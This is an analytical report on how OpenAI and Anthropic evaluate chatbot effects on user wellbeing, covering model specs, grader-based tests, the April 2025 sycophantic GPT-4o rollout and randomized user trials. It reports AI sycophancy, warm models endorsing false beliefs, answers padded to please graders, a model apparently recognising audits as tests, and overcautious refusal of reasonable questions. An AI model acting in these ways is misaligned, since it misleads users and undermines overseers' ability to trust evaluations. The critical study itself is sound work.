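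*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to weigh "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests." If a user mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. Claude should not flatter people or encourage excessive reliance on itself. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

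Askell and colleagues want people to return to Claude as they would to a good friend, because it does them good rather than out of compulsion. They write, "We want people to leave their interactions with Claude feeling better off." Researchers could measure that by asking people, but flattery also makes people feel better for a while, so a good score right after a conversation would not show that Claude had contributed to their long-term flourishing.

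The constitution mostly explains values and asks for judgment instead of laying down rules, and one reason concerns wellbeing. Askell and colleagues worry that if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, Claude would learn a broader lesson: "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself." A protective rule could plausibly backfire this way, but they offer this as their current understanding and give no data for it.

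Businesses that build products on Claude can also restrict what it does, for example by telling it not to discuss emotionally difficult topics even if a user asks. The same model can therefore comfort a person in one app and change the subject in another, so researchers who studied the first app would learn little about the second.

In an August 2025 statement on what it optimizes ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well," and added that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. If someone asks whether to leave their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through and leave the decision to them. The company holds itself to a single test: "if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured?" That is a decent question for an engineer to ask before a launch, but the answer depends on how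 OpenAI's staff feel, and the founders of .b and D.A.R.E. would surely have felt reassured about their own programs.

OpenAI states its aims at greater length in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) described a commitment to optimize for users' benefit instead of revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site." Like return visits, hours of use don't show whether the use was beneficial.

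On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The last two bear most closely on wellbeing. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work they can rely on.

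The new Spec also covers what a model should do when it thinks a user is making a mistake, such as sending an angry email they might later regret. The model can point out the possible regret, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. Anthropic aims for a similar balance, and both companies appeal to what people would want on reflection. Neither document settles how a model should work that out for a user it has just met.

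Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sees OpenAI, which writes rules for action, moving further apart from Anthropic, which describes a character. The revision cut back sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious, which OpenAI classed as style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a style. The experiment with the loving and flourishing personas partly supports his objection, since similar wording changed how sycophantic a model was as well as how it sounded. But it is unknown whether users were better off with the old wording.

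Both companies acknowledge that their models may fall short of these documents. Askell and colleagues warn that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior may not match the constitution. OpenAI said in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report that relays Reuters. In March, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented OpenAI's tests of how closely its models follow the Spec.

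### What the companies released, and the evidence they gave

OpenAI publishes dates for most of its changes, so they are the easiest to follow. The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and lists the evidence that came with each announcement.

| Date | Change | Evidence at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 4, 2025 | Break reminders in long ChatGPT sessions | No data on users |
| October 3, 2025 | Training for GPT-5 Instant, a fast ChatGPT model, in recognizing distress, calming the conversation and pointing to crisis services | Advice from mental health experts; performance equal to that of a slower OpenAI model |
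| October 27, 2025 | Model Spec guidance on delusions and mania, and against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance | Examples of suitable answers |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's account of its crisis-line banner and work on sycophancy in Claude | Tests of Claude's answers |
| December 18, 2025 | Model Spec principles for users aged 13 to 17 | No data on users |
| January 22, 2026 | A more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant; users could still pick another style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji | No data on users |
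| August 18, 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Tests of the model's answers; early gains in student performance from a study feature |

None of these announcements included a measured improvement in users' mental health, loneliness or sleep. The changes may still have helped, and the case for launching before testing is much stronger for some than for others.

The case for releasing changes quickly is strongest for the handling of distress, because a company shouldn't wait a year to fix a model that misses signs that someone is in danger. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. More than 90 physicians in over 30 countries helped it write criteria for judging long conversations. But the comparison OpenAI reported in October showed only that its faster model had caught up with its slower one, which had been handling the most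 sensitive conversations until then, and not what happened to the people in those conversations.

The guidance on emotional reliance is harder to judge. OpenAI gave it the highest level of authority in the Spec, so neither a business nor a user can switch it off, even if the user thinks of ChatGPT as a companion. If the model encourages a lonely person to call a friend, she may do so, or she may have no friend to call and feel that even the chatbot is trying to get rid of her. We can't tell from examples of well-written answers which reaction is more common.

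Personality settings at least let a user who finds the default personality too chatty choose a cooler one. But users who never open the settings menu get whatever OpenAI has picked, so for them the default works like a universal program.

ChatGPT for Teens is the closest of these to a school program. OpenAI automatically places people in it if they say they are 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. It encourages breaks and regularly identifies itself as AI. It should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

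OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that developmental science and expert advice informed these protections. Kuyken and colleagues also had a good theory and expert advice when they began MYRIAD. The announcement's only evidence that teenagers benefit concerns Study Mode, which guides pupils through a problem with questions instead of giving them the answer. OpenAI reports "promising gains in student performance" from its early evaluation of such tools. Those gains don't show that break reminders make teenagers less dependent on the chatbot or help them sleep better.

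### Nineteen days against a year

The Mindfulness in Schools Project took about a decade to reach 540,000 children, by its own estimate. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI can start rolling out a new default to them the day it announces it.

OpenAI changed the conversational style of its models five times in 18 weeks in 2026. On January 22, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Nineteen days later, on February 10, it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone". On March 3, it released GPT-5.3 Instant, with fewer caveats and a smoother conversational style, which it said reflected user feedback. On March 16, it cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of answers. On May 28, it made GPT-5.5 Instant more natural in everyday conversation.

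MYRIAD measured its main outcomes a year after the lessons began. A trial of the January 2026 personality on the same schedule would measure its main outcomes in January 2027, long after the personality had changed. Developers can also retire whole models within a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, which it released in August 2025 and removed from ChatGPT the following February.

An AI company can undo a mistake far faster than a school system can. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, when automated monitoring detected more flagged content. But this kind of monitoring catches problems that appear in the text of conversations within days. If a warmer personality led people to see slightly less of their friends over six months, the text might contain nothing to flag, and OpenAI would have changed the personality several times by then.

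## What evidence do developers publish, and what can it show?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a lot of evidence about how their models respond to people in distress, and nearly all of it concerns what the models write. Much of it comes from model graders, language models that score another model's answers against written criteria. Clinicians also rate answers, and software searches real conversations for signs of trouble. These methods can show whether a model behaves as intended. The companies also give a new version to a small group of users and look at their ratings and usage, which can show whether people like it. None of these methods measures whether users are better off.

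### How OpenAI arrived at "65-80%"

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, talk of suicide or self-harm, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a 65% to 80% drop in undesired answers, meaning those that don't fully comply with guides that OpenAI wrote and outside experts reviewed.

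| Topic | Model grader: acceptable answers, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Clinicians: fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o | Real conversations: estimated fall compared with August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% and 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% and 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% and 97% | 42% | about 80% |

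The model grader scored answers in more than 1,000 test conversations on each topic. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so a score of 92% doesn't mean that 8% of distressed users got a bad answer. OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance. A high score therefore shows that the model learned OpenAI's idea of a good answer, much as a pupil who scores well on a mindfulness quiz has learned what the teacher said.

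Failures on emotional reliance fell 94% by the grader's count, from 50% to 3%, but only 42% by the clinicians'. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the grader's baseline was the August version of GPT-5 and the clinicians' was GPT-4o. But the grader may also have passed answers from the new model that the clinicians would have failed. Checking this would require OpenAI to publish the grader's and the clinicians' verdicts on the same answers.

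The clinicians, who were psychiatrists and psychologists, reviewed more than 1,800 answers and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable. How good that is depends on how often they called answers undesirable. If they did so half the time, two people rating at random at that rate would agree 50% of the time, and 74%, the middle of the clinicians' range, would be respectable. If they did so only a fifth of the time, random raters would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and 74% would be barely better than chance.

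Such disagreement doesn't invalidate the comparison, because random differences between raters largely cancel out over hundreds of answers, but it suggests that experts lack a settled view of what helps. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to people, and the model replies that it is there to add to the good things people offer, not to replace them. Psychologists might disagree about whether this reply is kind or dismissive. Knowing how users felt a month later would help settle the question, but the clinicians saw only the text.

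### Counting rare conversations

For the last column of the table, OpenAI had to find the relevant conversations among all the others. It estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At that size, 0.15% is about 1.5 million people a week.

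Rare events are hard to count. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 conversations involve a real crisis, and that a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will raise about 500 false alarms, so only about 15% of the conversations it flags will be real crises. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

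These counts have a big advantage over test conversations because they come from real people. A company can use them to check whether a new model has started answering badly in situations its testers never imagined. They are less useful for tracking users' health. If the share of conversations about suicide fell after an update, users might be feeling better, or they might have learned that ChatGPT responds with a helpline number and stopped raising the subject.

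### Can a model grader be trusted?

Developers depend on model graders despite their flaws because graders, unlike clinicians, can read thousands of conversations overnight and apply the same criteria to every new version of a chatbot.

The flaws matter most when the model under test has learned to write what the grader rewards. Suppose an old and a new model both give good answers 70% of the time, and the grader passes all of those. The grader also passes 20% of the old model's bad answers, so the old model scores 76%. The new model has learned to add a sympathetic opening and a helpline number to its bad answers, so the grader passes 80% of them and it scores 94%, even though it gives no more good answers than the old one.

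Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which accompanies a $5 million grant program for outside researchers, recommends that researchers compare the grader's verdicts with those of human experts, publish how often the two agree, and read a sample of conversations themselves. It also suggests using a grader other than the models being tested, and lists "a model grades itself or its relatives" as a common fault.

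It also recommends that researchers test for two opposite failures. A model can harm a user by complying with a dangerous request, or it can refuse a reasonable one, such as a nurse's question about warning signs of suicide. If researchers tested only for harmful compliance, a model that refused to discuss suicide at all would get a perfect score.

Anthropic's criteria are sensible, and OpenAI's October 2025 report meets some of them. OpenAI used clinicians and reported how often they agreed with one another, but not how often the grader agreed with the clinicians. All of the criteria concern the design of the test and the model's answers, so a test could meet every one without anyone measuring users' wellbeing.

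Another weakness is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic measures sycophancy partly through automated audits, in which one Claude model plays a user over dozens of exchanges and another grades the conversation. In November 2026, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated its audits as tests and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of transcripts, and criticizes it for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. These audits cover much more than wellbeing, so the 43% may not apply to conversations with a simulated lonely user, but a developer that relies on simulated users should check whether it does.

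Independent testers have begun to make simulations more realistic. In August 2026 Transluce, a research lab, published a test of 77 variants of AI models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the lab anonymized information about how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes respond poorly in less clear-cut cases, such as role-play about suicide. Transluce doesn't sell a chatbot, so its results give independent support to the developers' claim that their models' behavior has improved.

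Most tests of this kind concentrate on emergencies. OpenAI built MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to cover ordinary situations too, such as a difficult relationship or everyday stress. Far more people have these conversations than have a crisis, so small effects on each person could add up to a large total effect, as with a universal program in schools. Good answers are also harder to define in ordinary situations. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help someone hurt themselves, but psychologists could disagree about whether it should encourage someone to forgive their sister.

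### The same model, with and without its instructions

Anthropic tests Claude on both single messages and longer conversations. In its December 2025 report, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, compared with 97.2% for the older Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 was therefore only 1.4 percentage points better on single messages, but it was 30 points better in longer conversations.

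The gap was even larger on a harder test. Anthropic took real conversations in which users had discussed mental health struggles with older models, and had newer models continue them from the middle. This is harder because a model treats the earlier answers as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, even if they were bad. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. A developer that tested only single messages would have missed most of this improvement, and could just as easily miss a decline.

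Anthropic ran those tests without the system prompt that Claude receives on Anthropic's website and app. More recently, it has tested models with and without it. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's September 2026 report on the model's safety and abilities, gives these results for longer conversations about suicide and self-harm.

| | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
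| Appropriate, no system prompt | 60% (± 14) | 69% (± 9) | 63% (± 10) | 58% (± 14) |
| Appropriate, with Claude.ai's system prompt | 94% (± 7) | 90% (± 9) | 90% (± 6) | 100% |

A page of instructions made more difference than the choice of model. This benefits people who use Claude through Anthropic's app. But other companies that build products on these models write their own instructions, and Anthropic can only encourage them to add similar safeguards. Someone who talks to Fable 5.1 through another company's app may get behavior closer to the first row.

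The margins of error are wide. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, a margin of 14 points corresponds to about 50 independent conversations. Anthropic's own guidance suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with several exchanges. The card rightly treats the differences between recent models as too small to conclude much from.

These scores are also hard to compare with older ones. Opus 4.5 scored 86% without a system prompt in December 2025, and Fable 5.1 scored 60% nine months later. Anthropic updates its tests regularly and didn't rerun Opus 4.5 for this table, so readers can't tell whether the newer model is worse or the test got harder.

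Experts at Anthropic also read the conversations, and their observations are more informative than the percentages. Fable 5.1 asked users directly about suicidal thoughts more often than Mythos 5, an earlier model. It was also less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm that involve discomfort. Clinicians dispute these substitutes, and research has not shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm. But Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, or validated users' fears about seeking help. Anthropic changed the system prompt before launch to address this and reported that the change partially worked.

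The advice about substitutes is a rare case in which a developer judged an answer partly by whether research has shown that it helps people. No such research exists for most of what a chatbot might say to a distressed person, so the experts have to rely on their judgment.

Some outsiders think Anthropic presents such results too favorably. In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects, and that a new system prompt had largely fixed the problem. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that the card mentions this decline quietly under a reassuring headline, and adds that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 report similar declines. The criticism is a little harsh, since Anthropic disclosed the problem in the card's opening summary. Publishing a bad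 result is better than what many school programs did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

### How a sycophantic GPT-4o passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when user ratings outweigh other evidence. OpenAI published a detailed account a week after the release.

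OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals can reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

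The updated model then went through the usual checks:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide. None of the tests that decided on a launch tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.
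- In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Expert testers, who talk to each new model to get a feel for it, had doubts. Some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

A few experts felt vaguely uneasy, but the numbers from OpenAI's other checks were good. OpenAI relied on the numbers and later called that decision "the wrong call."

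OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion from the numbers partly because it had trained the model on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same ratings as one of the measures in the A/B test. A good result on that measure showed that the training had made people press the thumbs-up button, but it was not an independent check on the model.

A/B tests normally assign users by chance, so the design of this one wasn't the problem. The problem was that it recorded ratings, preferences and usage over a short period. A user whom ChatGPT has encouraged to send a furious email may well press thumbs-up before finding out how the recipient reacts. In its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

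The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B test looked good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers' impressions, make sycophancy tests part of the launch process, release some updates first to volunteers who would give detailed feedback, and announce even subtle changes. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

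These changes make a similar episode less likely. But they mostly add more checks on the model's answers and more opinions from people who enjoy testing chatbots, so OpenAI can't learn from them whether users are better off with a given version.

Ratings are still useful for checking whether a feature makes ordinary conversations worse before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI later developed safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognize risks that only become clear over time. In internal tests of everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't spoil ordinary conversations, but their benefit to people at risk has to be shown in some other way.

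### What else changes when a model becomes warmer?

Training a model to have one trait can change others. The clearest experiment comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic* (2025). They trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to give warmer answers, then tested them on tasks where mistakes matter, such as answering medical questions and rejecting conspiracy theories.

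The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. So someone who is upset and wrong about a medicine would be especially likely to get a sympathetic answer that doesn't correct the mistake.

Any extra training might damage a model, so the researchers also trained models in the same way to be *cold*. The cold models stayed about as accurate as the originals, so the errors seem to have come from the warmth itself or something that comes with it in human writing. People often soften the truth to protect someone's feelings, and a model that learns to write like a comforting friend may learn to do the same.

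The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard ability tests. A developer that ran only those tests would have concluded that the new personality was harmless, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Anthropic has seen a similar tension in its own models. In a test described in its December 2025 report, three Claude models took over older conversations, some of which may have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 changed course 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic attributes the differences to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which users sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus.

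Yet Opus 4.5 did extremely well on Anthropic's automated audits, where the conversation starts afresh. All three models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 can be one of the least sycophantic models available on one test and the worst of the three on the other, because avoiding flattery from the start and stopping it partway through are different skills. Publishing only one of these results would have been misleading, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both. The low figures for stopping partway through may understate the models' ability, since Anthropic didn't select conversations that had definitely gone wrong, and some may have had nothing to correct.

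A trained character may also fade when the task changes. Researchers reported in May 2026 that trained personas scored about 0.86 to 0.94 in chat but only 0.29 to 0.55 in email tasks. A company that trains a model to be caring and tests it in chat can't assume that the same character, or the same side effects, will appear when the model drafts emails.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the models most people use now. Small open models often have had little training to counteract a new trait, while OpenAI and Anthropic can train against sycophancy, measure the result and try again. The Oxford figure of 10 to 30 points is therefore a poor estimate for a current commercial model. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because it appeared in GPT-4o as well as in small models, and Anthropic describes the same conflict in models it had trained carefully to avoid sycophancy. A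 developer that makes its chatbot warmer should expect it to become somewhat less honest until the developer's own tests show otherwise.

### When is a surrogate outcome good enough?

Scores, ratings and conversation counts are surrogate outcomes if a developer uses them as evidence that people are better off. One reason to use them anyway is that a developer can't wait a year for the results of each personality update.

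Some outcomes are also too rare to measure directly. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users would have a medical emergency involving self-harm during a trial, and a better model would reduce this by a fifth. The trial would need about 3.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT has enough users, but OpenAI would also need to know what happened to them, which could mean linking chats to hospital records, and few people would welcome that. It would also be wrong to withhold a crisis response that is probably better just to make the groups comparable.

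Surrogate measures have often failed to predict the outcomes they stand in for. D.A.R.E. and prison visits, for example, improved teenagers' attitudes but not their behavior. Engagement failed as a surrogate in the chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues, where the more engaging models brought no discernible benefit.

A surrogate needs the least supporting evidence when the model's answer is itself the harm, or very close to it. If a model tells a suicidal person how to hurt themselves, or gives someone false medical information, developers don't need a trial to establish that the answer is bad. A test that counts such answers is good enough to justify blocking a launch, and a fall in the count is a real improvement in safety.

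A surrogate can be good enough to serve as a warning but too weak to prove a benefit. If an update doubles a model's sycophancy score, the company can justify delaying the launch for a few days even if the score is an imperfect measure of harm. But if the score halves, the company has shown only that it reduced one plausible cause of harm, and users may also have lost some encouragement that was doing them good.

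Claims about loneliness, self-esteem or healthy use need more support, because a good answer could plausibly have no effect on the user or even harm them. When a model encourages a lonely user to see friends, its score goes up whether or not the user sees them. Before relying on such a score, a developer would need experiments that changed the model's behavior and measured both the score and users' loneliness. If higher-scoring versions repeatedly left users less lonely, across different groups, the developer could use the score instead of measuring loneliness when testing the next small update.

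A correlation between warm, supportive answers and lower loneliness among users doesn't show that the answers reduce loneliness. Cheerful people may be less lonely to begin with, and may also get warmer answers because they write cheerful messages.

Even a surrogate that has passed this test can stop working once a company trains its models to raise it. The models may raise the score without helping users, as GPT-4o did with the thumbs-up button. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some measures out of training and occasionally rechecking the score against users' outcomes.

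For features such as Anthropic's crisis banner, a developer can also choose a surrogate closer to the outcome. It could count how often the banner appears, how often people click on it, or how many of them then speak to a counselor. The last count at least shows how many people reached someone who could help, whereas the number of appearances would rise if the detector became oversensitive.

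## What have randomized trials with chatbot users found?

University and government researchers, and in one case OpenAI, have randomly assigned people to chatbots and measured how they felt days or weeks later. Most of these trials compared one way of chatting with another, so they can show whether a warm character is better for people than a cool one, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot. The few trials that included people without a chatbot mostly tested apps built to improve mental health, and most of the favorable results come from these few trials.

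### Does a friendlier chatbot leave people better off?

Kirk and colleagues, who work mainly at Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran the most detailed test of a chatbot's character. They recruited 2,028 British adults who resembled the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant got one of five versions of Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager to bond, and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

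The researchers made the five versions by steering, which means changing a language model's internal activity as it writes. The model represents the conversation as long lists of numbers, which change from one layer of the model to the next. The researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of answers, in which one answer tried to build a bond with the user and the other avoided doing so. They used these pairs to find a single list of numbers that made the bonding answers more likely when added to the model's activity at one layer, and less likely when subtracted. The five versions used this list at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

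A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a change of manner halfway through a conversation, models following instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. Stronger steering also made the model much more sycophantic, so the trial tested a mixture of warmth and sycophancy.

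After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the two warm versions 11 points higher than the two cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because the warm versions became less interesting and partly because people got used to the cold ones.

Attachment, by contrast, was higher with the warm versions. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended, and those with a warm version scored 6 points higher. They also felt about 10 points better understood, and by the end they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Sadness rose over the month in every group, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. But the feeling of being understood declined, and did so faster with the warm versions.

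The warm and cold versions did not differ measurably in their effects on people's health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into two scores. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The emotional health interval is narrow enough to rule out an average difference much larger than 0.05 SD in either direction over four weeks. The social health interval allows for a slightly larger benefit from warmth. However, both comparisons are with a cold chatbot, so the results would look the same if every version had helped or harmed people equally.

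People found the half-strength version most engaging and became most attached to it, while the warmer full-strength version put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a dial setting of about 0.28, not far below the most appealing one.

### One more dependent user in every 23?

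An average of zero could hide a minority who were becoming dependent. To check, Kirk and colleagues calculated whether each person's liking for the model and their sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose or fell over the month. They treated falling liking combined with rising sadness as a sign of dependency, because people with addictions often keep wanting things they no longer enjoy. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. One extra person showed this pattern for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one.

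That is an increase of about 4 people in 100, and the estimate is quite uncertain. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and got a p-value of 0.025. The corresponding 95% interval runs from roughly zero to almost 9 extra people in 100. The pattern is also much milder than "dependency" suggests. Someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly would count, even if they never thought about the chatbot on weekends.

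The estimate was higher for a combination closer to real companionship. The researchers found one extra case for every 11 people when they compared those who discussed emotional topics with a warm version to those who debated government policy with a cold one. I take both figures as a reason to measure dependence properly in longer trials, not as a forecast of how many ChatGPT users will become dependent.

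Some of the study's other findings compare people who chatted with the model for a month with a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single session and answered a second survey about a month later. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to them. People in the month-long study were twice as likely to choose to say goodbye to the model at the end, and they were more interested in future AI companionship. Those who had debated policy for a month also had slightly better emotional health than those who had chatted once, by 0.09 SD. (The interval printed with that estimate, 0.08 to 0.25, is so lopsided that one of the numbers is probably a misprint.) These differences could reflect who joined each study, so they can't establish whether chatting for a month is better than chatting once.

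### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

The Oxford researchers who had found that warm models make more mistakes later tested how flattery affects users, with colleagues at Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement is most likely to be harmful there.

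Over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic version felt no better than those who used the neutral or challenging versions, and they didn't spend less time with others. But they were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.20 SD). They were also closer to preferring the AI over friends and family for personal advice.

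The researchers suggest that easy understanding from a chatbot makes friends seem less understanding by comparison. People in the neutral group felt more understood by humans than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. In a further study of 1,099 people, the team tested another explanation, that a flattering chatbot turns people against the friends they are complaining about. They found no increase in blame after a single conversation, although repeated conversations might have a different effect.

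Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the other signs of a change in people's relationships were weak. For example, participants did not report feeling significantly less understood by other people. I'd want another trial to repeat the result before treating it as established. If one does, the result will be a good example of a harm that a developer would miss by asking only about mood.

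### People can like a chatbot that does them no good

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

A company that used these preferences to choose a personality would pick a flattering one, and it would pick a warm one if it went by engagement in the first session of Kirk's trial. A longer test would reduce the mistake but might not prevent it, because after a month the warm versions still had a 4-point lead in engagement and no detectable advantage in health.

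In Kirk's trial, helpfulness ratings would have been a less misleading guide for a developer than engagement. Participants rated the warm and cold versions as about equally helpful, with a difference of 0.2 points out of 100, and that judgment stayed stable over the month. People seem able to tell an enjoyable conversation from a useful one when asked about usefulness, though helpfulness ratings don't measure health.

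Enjoyment also has some value in itself. People's mood improved slightly more after talking to a warm version than to a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100, though this advantage faded over the month. A company could reasonably offer a friendly chatbot because people enjoy it. The results are a problem only if the company claims that the friendliness is good for users' mental health.

### Does it help to talk to a chatbot about a problem?

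In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of a chatbot's advice. They randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a problem with their health, career or relationships, or their hobbies. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, and two have ties to Limbic AI, which makes AI for mental health care.

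Two to three weeks after a single chat, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, since GPT-4o gives suggestions on any subject. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate in the problem group from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

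An automatic grader, trained on examples rated by clinicians and other professionals, checked every message. After a manual review, the researchers judged that only 0.09% of messages might contain harmful advice. Without the safeguards, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these messages. The system replaced flagged messages before they appeared, so no participant saw one, and the trial did not test what happens when people follow harmful advice. The professionals who rated the examples showed only slight to fair agreement about what counted as harmful.

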